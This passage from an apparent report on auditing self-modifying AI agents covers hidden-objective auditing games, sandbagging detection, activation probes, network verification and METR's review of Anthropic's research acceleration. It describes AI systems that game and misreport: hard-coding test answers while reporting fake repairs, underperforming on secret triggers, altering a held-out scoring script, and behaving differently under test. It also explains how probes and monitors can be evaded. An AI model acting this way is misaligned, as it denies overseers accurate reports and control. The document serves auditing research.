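The proof holds only if the state completely determines the improver. In practice, the same agent may by chance have different improvers in different runs, which provides some information. The proof also assumes that the improver can be separated from the rest of the agent. In the bug-repairing agent, the improver may rely on search tools elsewhere in the scaffold, and an auditor would have to decide whether those tools move with it.

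### What teams compared instead

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and the proposed method performs better in 22 of those. Only 4 ran a swap test from identical starting points at a matched budget. Another 3 used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets matched.

Another 7 studies ran the whole loop twice, once with an improver that could change and once with a fixed one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, scored 11 points higher than its version with a fixed improver. This suggests that letting the improver change helped over the run, but the two runs produced different agents along the way, so the comparison does not isolate the later improver's skill. Another 9 studies made other comparisons, such as freezing an adaptive evaluator, and 3 made none.

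Four studies have run real swap tests, with mixed results. MetaRSI made two copies of one system and improved each with a different improver. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In STOP, an early system from 2023 whose improver rewrites itself, the later improver was better when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. MASS, whose gains come from model judges, also ran a swap test.

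*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth et al., 2026) reports one of the most informative tests, which compared an evolved research agent with a human-engineered one as improvers. Each agent ran three times from the same starting point. The results were 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the comparison inconclusive. The evolved agent had also altered a held-out scoring script, so an auditor should protect the final test as carefully as the kernel's own test.

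The count of four depends on a strict rule that only the improver may differ. Chen and colleagues exclude SwarmRSI, a system of scientific agents, because the research state it carried into new tasks included parts of earlier solutions. Including it would raise the share from 15% to 19%.

### Limits of the survey

The survey covers only arXiv papers that use a particular phrase in their title or abstract. This restriction was meant to make the search reproducible, but it leaves out similar systems under other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. As a check, the survey also coded 20 well-known works selected by another survey, 18 of which fell outside its own search criteria. The pattern was similar, with 45% testing on tasks unused for selection and 25% auditing at least two reruns. Of the 8 that claim a better improver, only STOP met the strict rule. The survey excludes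 the transfer experiment in Hyperagents because the task agent was transferred together with the meta agent, but Hyperagents also includes a test that transferred only the meta agent, which seems to meet the rule. The 20 works are not a random sample, so they don't show how common these tests are in the wider field.

The codes record only what papers report. A team may have repeated its loop five times and described only one run. Nobody independently checked which records the authors excluded. Testing on tasks that were not used for selection may be becoming more common. Among studies posted since September 2026, 66% did this, compared with 46% of earlier ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

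Companies' internal systems, which may be the most advanced, are mostly missing, as they are from the larger collection of Chen, Wang and Qu.

### What to ask a developer for

Most of these requirements come from earlier surveys. According to Chen and colleagues, Hao Wu and colleagues had already asked for sealed test tasks, scheduled checkpoints, repeated runs and a swap test, which they call a paired probe. Kaiqi Wang and colleagues match the audit to the part that changes, from single answers up to the criteria for success. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the sources of feedback, from formal verifiers down to a system's judgement of itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give more separate attention to repeatability and to the grader's independence, and they count how often published studies supply the evidence.

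Two newer papers on robots and other physical systems set stricter tests for the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires the later improver's gain to be positive as well as larger than the original's. If the original improver lowers an agent's score by 4 points and the later one lowers it by 1, the later improver wins the swap test by 3 points but still does harm. Luo and colleagues add a test of recursion, in which the updated improver revises itself twice from the same starting point, once with everything it has learned and once with only its earlier knowledge. If the revision made with everything it has learned is not the better improver, the newer knowledge has not helped the system improve its own improvement procedure.

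An auditor of the bug-repairing agent should therefore ask the developer which of the five claims it is making and request the material needed to test that claim. For the product claim, that material is the original and current versions of the agent, a record of every use of the test bugs, and a grader checked against real test runs on recent patches. A judge that was accurate on the first version's patches may not be accurate after hundreds of changes selected for the high scores it gave them. The auditor should switch off further updates during the test, as in the offline evaluations that *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes. Otherwise the agent's notes file could change between the first bug and the last.

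To check repeatability, the auditor needs the results of every run the developer started, including abandoned ones. Two successful runs are a minimum, but a loop that works only half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. If more runs would cost too much, the developer can limit the claim to the one run that took place.

A swap test needs archived improvers that still run on the original agent. It also needs budgets measured in the same unit of computation, because twenty proposals from a later improver may use far more computation than twenty from the original. The auditor should also ask for a record of changes to the evaluator and repairs made by people, with scores on a fixed set of tasks before and after each one.

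An auditor who worries about accelerating improvement should ask for the swap test even when the developer makes no claim about the improver, because the lack of a test doesn't show that the improver has stayed the same. An inconclusive test with three runs per side could have missed a modest advantage, so the auditor also needs to know the smallest difference it could have detected.

Finally, the auditor should ask for permission tests on the same versions. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026), agents that evolved with the SkillOpt method did better on ordinary tasks, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. They also sought out more information and encountered more attacker-controlled content. Although they were less likely overall to fall for this content when they encountered it, unauthorized state changes became more common in all three lines of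 agents in the study.

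## Auditing the trained model inside the system

Permission tests show how an agent behaves in the situations tested. Neither these tests nor a proof about the kernel shows what else the model inside the agent has learned. The bug-repairing agent's kernel treats the model as a file of billions of numbers. It can confirm that the file's hash hasn't changed and that the agent writes only to the project folder. But suppose the model learned a bad habit in its original training. When it can't repair a bug, it writes code that returns the exact answers the tests expect, and reports the bug as repaired. The kernel would count each of these cases as a success, even though its own code has no errors.

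To find such a habit, an auditor has to examine the model. The auditor can study its answers to questions, measure its internal values as it runs, or try to prove properties of the calculation it performs.

### Auditing games

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which they train a property into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) describes a game with four teams. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means seeking high scores by exploiting flaws in how training scored it, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective.

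That result is promising, but it comes from a single model. Human teams cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents later that year. The original game also had no harmless models built to look suspicious, so it did not measure how auditors handle misleading evidence.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hard-coding test answers for impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that describe it. The team then trained every model to stop confessing, using two methods, the stronger of which also penalized confessions.

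The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if at least one guess was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
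| Prompts from a helper model that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forced beginnings for the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best methods make the model produce text outside its usual role, where its training against confessing has less effect. The helper mattered because it tried many different inputs at once. Without the helper, the agent often ignored the method, and it never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Pushing models towards honesty backfired because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

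Success also depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% of the time on models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. In the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of audits of document-trained models but averaged only about 31% on the rest. A self-modifying system that retrains on records of its own successful jobs learns from examples, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for it.

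A real audit could also be harder than these rates suggest. Ten guesses are generous, and because every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

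A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In a self-modifying system, sandbagging could hide growing capabilities, and a check for bounded growth would then give false reassurance.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger, and the other three were harmless. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

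| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one model, Oak, in the first phase and two, Cedar and Maple, in the second. The rules required estimates of at least 90% for sandbaggers and at most 50% for harmless models, which probably made the estimates more extreme.

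Reading transcripts failed against Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model that the red team had trained to match the next-word probabilities of a related 8-billion-parameter model. Cedar's mistakes therefore looked like those of a real weaker model. The blue team was using the same small model as a trusted reference. Yew was a copy of that small model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the blue team still found Yew's behaviour suspicious.

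Prompting also misled the team. The team tried different instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual jumps in performance, but harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers.

The most useful technique was to train a model on one correct solution from a test and measure how much its score on that test rose. This exposed Cedar's underperformance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, where a later check found a rise of 35 percentage points. But the same training raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so a rise alone does not prove that a model was hiding its ability. Training on one test and measuring another helped with Cedar's broad underperformance but missed selective underperformance like Oak's.

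Taylor and colleagues stress that a game with so few models and only one blue team cannot give reliable detection rates. The game does show that a motivated developer can defeat a serious audit based on transcripts and prompts.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple formula that turns these activations into a score for some property, such as dishonesty.

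To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers collect activations from examples labeled honest or dishonest. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and dishonest statements gave values near (3, 1) while honest ones gave values near (1, 3). Subtracting the second number from the first would give about 2 for dishonest statements and −2 for honest ones. Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers, each with its own weight. The probe may still respond to some other difference between the two sets of examples instead of dishonesty.

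In the sandbagging game, the blue team trained probes on statements that a model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, so the probes gave the right answer where transcripts and prompts had failed. But the team did not trust the probes enough to act on this result. Double negatives also raised the scores of Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended.

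A good way to check a probe is to tell the model to underperform and see whether the probe's score rises, and the team used this check. One of Oak's probes failed it, so the team correctly ignored that probe.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns without labelled examples. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these patterns. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it appears.

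In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders added little to ordinary chat overall, but they did help with models that argue against AI regulation. In one group of such models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it forced the model's replies to begin with text suggested by a helper. For a model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder found a pattern for the input and output format of programming problems. This was a useful clue to the hard-coding, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

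### Models that describe activations

Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, a model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the game and the word.

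Activation oracles were among the most useful tools in AuditBench that read or change a model's internal state. Taken together, the five tools of this kind raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by more than three points on average for both types.

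*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that evaluating an oracle is difficult because it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. This cannot explain every success, since *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool that gave a different answer for each of three models that had different secret words but had processed the same text.

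That tool, a natural language autoencoder, uses two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions should contain the information needed to reconstruct the activation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations add anything to questioning the model. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to infer a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so such descriptions have less to add when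 the model is more capable.

They also gave Qwen tasks that a broken tool made impossible to complete, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". A description like this could alert an auditor to a fake repair by the bug-repairing agent.

However, the descriptions contain many false claims. A short period of extra training, with a judge rewarding true claims, made them much more accurate, but longer training on this reward made them vague. Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a passage takes less, and it made invented results easier to find as long as the passage was no longer than the invented text. But averaging made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

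The method did little to help predict how the model would behave if its prompt were different, which matters greatly in a self-modifying system. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which predictions of the effects of prompt edits were no better with several tools for reading activations, including this one, than with transcripts. An auditor therefore cannot yet use these tools instead of running the changed agent to judge a proposed edit.

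*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes more generally when these tools can help. Under its definitions, a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only if the activations contain something absent from the conversation, such as a secret that fine-tuning put into the weights.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification also works on neural networks, at least small ones. Suppose a tiny network decides whether an agent asks before deleting a file. Its input x, between 0 and 1, measures how recently anyone used the file. Two neurons compute

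a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x),

and the output is y = a − b. The agent asks if y is above 0.25, and the auditor wants to prove that it always asks. The simplest method carries the interval of possible values through the network.

1. Since x lies in [0, 1], x + 1 lies in [1, 2], and so does a.
2. For the same reason, b lies in [0, 1].
3. The smallest possible y is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2.

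The interval [0, 2] includes values below 0.25, so the proof fails. But the agent does always ask, because y = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x in the range. The calculation combined the lowest a, at x = 0, with the highest b, at x = 1, and these cannot occur together.

These errors build up with depth. If the output passes through a second copy of the network, the interval becomes [−1, 3], and after a third copy it becomes [−3, 4], although the true output is 1 each time.

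A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the input range. For x between 0 and 0.5, the same steps through the original network give y between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half of the range gives the same interval, so the two results together prove that the agent always asks. This becomes impractical with many inputs, since halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input, so that the two x's in the example cancel. They split the problem into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

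An annual competition shows how far these methods reach. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters as the largest network. On a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, the two best tools settled 20 of 21 questions, but only five input numbers could vary. For two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where every pixel could change slightly, the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions. One set tested vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but had at most 76,000 parameters. The models in AuditBench have 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

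Auditors also have to trust the verifier. The organizers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, and the developers of the second-placed tool built it with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. As with the proof assistants discussed earlier, auditors could rely less on trust if the verifier produced a proof that a small independent program could check, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

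Larger verifiers would still need an exact specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "the model does not fake repairs".

One set of tests in the competition involves classifying sentences. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. In one application, the network has to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The verifier proves that the network gives the right answer for every list of numbers within a range around a question and its rewordings. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. If a kernel contains a small learned filter, such as one that recognizes dangerous commands, an auditor could verify that filter in the same limited sense.

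### Using explanations to shorten proofs

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. A program that uses an explanation of the network can calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy with far less computation. An explanation that matches the network more closely allows a higher guaranteed minimum.

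The networks had only one layer. The explanations also did not account for small errors in each part of the calculation, so the proof had to assume the worst about them. These errors compounded, much like the intervals above, and the paper identifies this as a key obstacle. It suggests estimating typical behaviour instead, which would be easier but would no longer guarantee a minimum.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method and recommends it as a test of explanations. Testing explanations may be its most realistic use for now, since an auditor could apply the method to check a claim about how a small network works.

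### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only during the test. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can tell the two apart and change their behavior accordingly. The cue can be as small as the indentation of the list of available tools, which was the trigger in their model Oak. Oak underperformed on hacking tasks when the list was indented with the usual four spaces, and scored 13 percentage points higher when it was indented with two. An auditor would be unlikely to try changing the indentation by chance.

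Activations may reveal that a model has recognized a test. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used natural language autoencoders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an activation seeming to represent the belief "this is a test" could instead represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Auditors could compare these explanations by giving the model real jobs worded like tests and tests worded like real jobs.

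In a self-modifying agent, the cue could also be outside the model. The bug-repairing agent might write in its notes that all bugs from a certain folder have known repairs, and any version that reads the notes could then treat those bugs differently. An auditor should therefore search both the activations and the scaffold for signs of test recognition.

Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some deliberately planted behaviour cannot be detected by any efficient method.

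### Whether findings carry over to the next version

If a system changes every day, an auditor would like to reuse the tools and results of the last audit. Researchers have begun to test whether the tools still work after an update.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on versions of Apertus-8B from early in its initial training to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied them to versions from later in that training. The probes scored between 0.72 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they kept some predictive power through large changes to the weights. However, they predicted task performance, which may be easier to track than deception.

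*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model can also work on its distilled version, which has learned from a stronger model's reasoning, even though the activations rotate.

If a probe stops working, an auditor may be able to adapt it without new labels. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used this method to transfer probes, and a direction that controls refusals, across 110 pairs of models. They also calculated a score, again without labels, that estimates how well a transfer will work. An auditor could instead describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference activations. In *Relative Representations Enable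 Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes built this way over the whole network held up better than standard ones when the model was fine-tuned on refusals.

Reuse matters even more for tools that describe activations, because training a new one for each version could cost more than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder still worked on lightly fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on. Its reconstruction of activations became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested, which is a concern for audits of larger models.

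In all these experiments, researchers chose the updates, so none tested a long series of changes that a system proposed for itself. The auditor of such a system should recheck each tool on each new version, for example by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether the probe's score rises.

The results of an audit carry over to a later version of the model less well than the tools do. Further training can teach a model to conceal a behaviour that it already had. Stronger training against confessing made the AuditBench models harder to audit, so a search that finds nothing in the later version would be weaker evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

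Changing the scaffold can invalidate an audit result even if the model's weights are frozen. Suppose the bug-repairing agent contains a model like Oak, and the improver changes the tool list's indentation from four spaces to two. The kernel records a seemingly harmless layout edit and a higher score. The model's hacking ability also rises, although its weights haven't changed since the auditor examined them.

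A formal proof about a network normally covers one exact set of weights. Some verifiers, including NNV, a tool in the competition, can also consider small changes to the weights. A proof that covered a whole range of weights would remain valid as long as updates stayed within that range. A kernel could enforce this limit, but only for networks small enough to verify.

A tool can also lose its value to an auditor because the kernel uses it. Suppose a probe detects 95% of harmful changes, and the kernel rejects every change the probe flags. If the improver proposes 100 harmful changes that pass all the other tests, the kernel rejects about 95 and keeps about 5. An auditor who then runs the same probe will probably find none of the 5, because the probe already missed them. Training a model directly against a probe can have a stronger effect. Taylor and colleagues prohibited this in their game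 because earlier work had shown that models can learn to evade such detectors. An auditor should therefore keep some tools out of the acceptance rule and out of the improver's reach.

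## Audits carried out inside AI companies

An outside auditor can probe a model's activations, retrain it or search its notes only if the company that owns the model allows it. For years, companies often let outsiders do little more than send a model questions and read its answers. In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR got much more access at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying how quickly the company's models were improving and how much of that improvement was due to AI.

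### The access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Besides black-box and white-box access, they described "outside-the-box" access to a developer's training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Suppose the model in the bug-repairing agent deletes a user's files whenever a comment in the code contains a certain ten-character string. If each character can take 64 values, there are about 10¹⁸ possible strings, so an auditor with black-box access, who can only send queries, will almost certainly never find the right one. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make a deletion more likely. This doesn't always work, but it is far better than guessing. The auditor can also retrain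 the model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

Companies worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run white-box tests through a remote interface without giving them the weights, or having them work on the company's premises under legal agreements like those in other industries.

Later experiments only partly support this argument. In the auditing games, retraining a model exposed underperformance that prompting had not revealed, but tools for reading a model's activations often worked no better than ordinary chat with the model.

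For a self-modifying system, outside-the-box access probably matters most. The bug-repairing agent's acceptance rule, its write permissions and its log of rejected changes are all outside the model, so an auditor could have a complete copy of the weights and still not know which changes the kernel accepts.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far people can rely on an audit. Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. The levels do not measure how safe the company is.

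At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, using some non-public information. This is roughly the best of current practice. At level 2, they see more non-public information, examine the whole company and rely less on its statements. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification, and a level 4 audit should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

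For the bug-repairing agent, a level 1 auditor might test the current version and read the log of accepted changes that the developer supplies. A level 2 auditor might also interview the engineers and compare the log with the company's other records. A level 4 auditor would need evidence that no change had bypassed the log, and that evidence would have to be reliable even if the developer wanted to hide a change. Attested hardware and signed logs could supply some of that evidence, but nobody has combined them into an audit of a whole AI company.

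METR's work at Anthropic went well beyond testing a single system. But it was limited in time and relied on data Anthropic had collected, so it fell far short of level 4.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which comes to about 28 person-weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented their findings on 5 November.

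They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the data that Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
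- historical data on the efficiency of the company's algorithms and training
- figures for training compute and headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- counts of lines of code and proposed code changes, and spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance on a wide range of topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

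Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on drafts. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring this acceleration. Their help surely improved the work, but it also means that METR got much of its evidence through employees of the company it was assessing.

### How much faster the models improved

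The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses these numbers so that

score of m on b ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A single benchmark stops being informative once every model scores near 100%, but the index can continue to rise because it also includes harder benchmarks.

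METR compared the growth of the index before and after October 2025. Its central estimate implies that growth of 10 points a year before that date, for example, would have become 19 points a year after it. These are METR's main figures, including some that Bot Mutiny reports.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
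| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The 95% interval covers only the random error in one way of analysing the data. The second row shows that the choice of analysis matters at least as much, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR based its overall judgement on the interviews and other internal evidence as well as the index. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged some disagreement about it among its staff.

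METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration.

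METR estimated a higher acceleration than Anthropic because it included newer models that had not been released to the public. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Thezvi argues that data from public models alone could still have been explained as a single jump, with no lasting change in pace.

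An auditor who tests only released products may detect an acceleration months late. But the end of the trend line is based on only three models, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

### How much of the acceleration was due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Suppose the pace was 1 before October 2025 and is now 2. On the simplest reading, AI's growing contribution added 0.8, and the pace would otherwise be 1.2.

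METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's progress sped up, because the company did not start increasing its compute any faster. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If training compute kept growing as before, research must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from more compute and half from better methods. Compute still contributes 0.5, so for total progress to double, the contribution of better methods has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. The true proportions may be quite different, but a doubling in the growth of scores does not mean that research productivity doubled.

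Staff estimates of their productivity were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

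A randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 also gives reason for caution. Experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial provides little evidence about current productivity, but it shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

A simple model shows why even an accurate estimate of individual productivity would overstate the company's progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

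software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of people and AI. R&D compute is the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. If AI multiplied labour by 12 and compute stayed the same, progress would be 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

Tadepalli mainly argues that compute probably did not stay the same. Researchers with AI assistants have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and the equation attributes 55% of the change to labour and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in this proportion would leave 44% for AI. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because training a new model and running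 experiments are separate uses of chips.

Whether the lower share is right depends partly on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that compute's contribution too. The distinction matters for policy. Tadepalli argues that the large role of compute is a reason for rules that restrict R&D compute, and such rules could slow progress even if nobody restricted the use of AI assistants.

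Neither METR nor Tadepalli could rely on a controlled comparison. Such a comparison would require something like a swap test, in which similar research teams work on the same projects with the same compute, some using an older model and some using the current one.

### What Anthropic had said

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any domain. METR reviewed this argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

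Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR found in the autumn.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key domain. An auditor who records only "agrees" or "disagrees" would lose the distinction between accepting a conclusion and accepting the argument for it, which matters because a weak argument that happens to lead to the right answer for one model may lead to the wrong answer for the next.

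The review also led Anthropic to plan revisions to the report, and METR published a second review that took them into account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites. METR had received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability could by then no longer distinguish stronger models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

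Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

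That criticism is fair. A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

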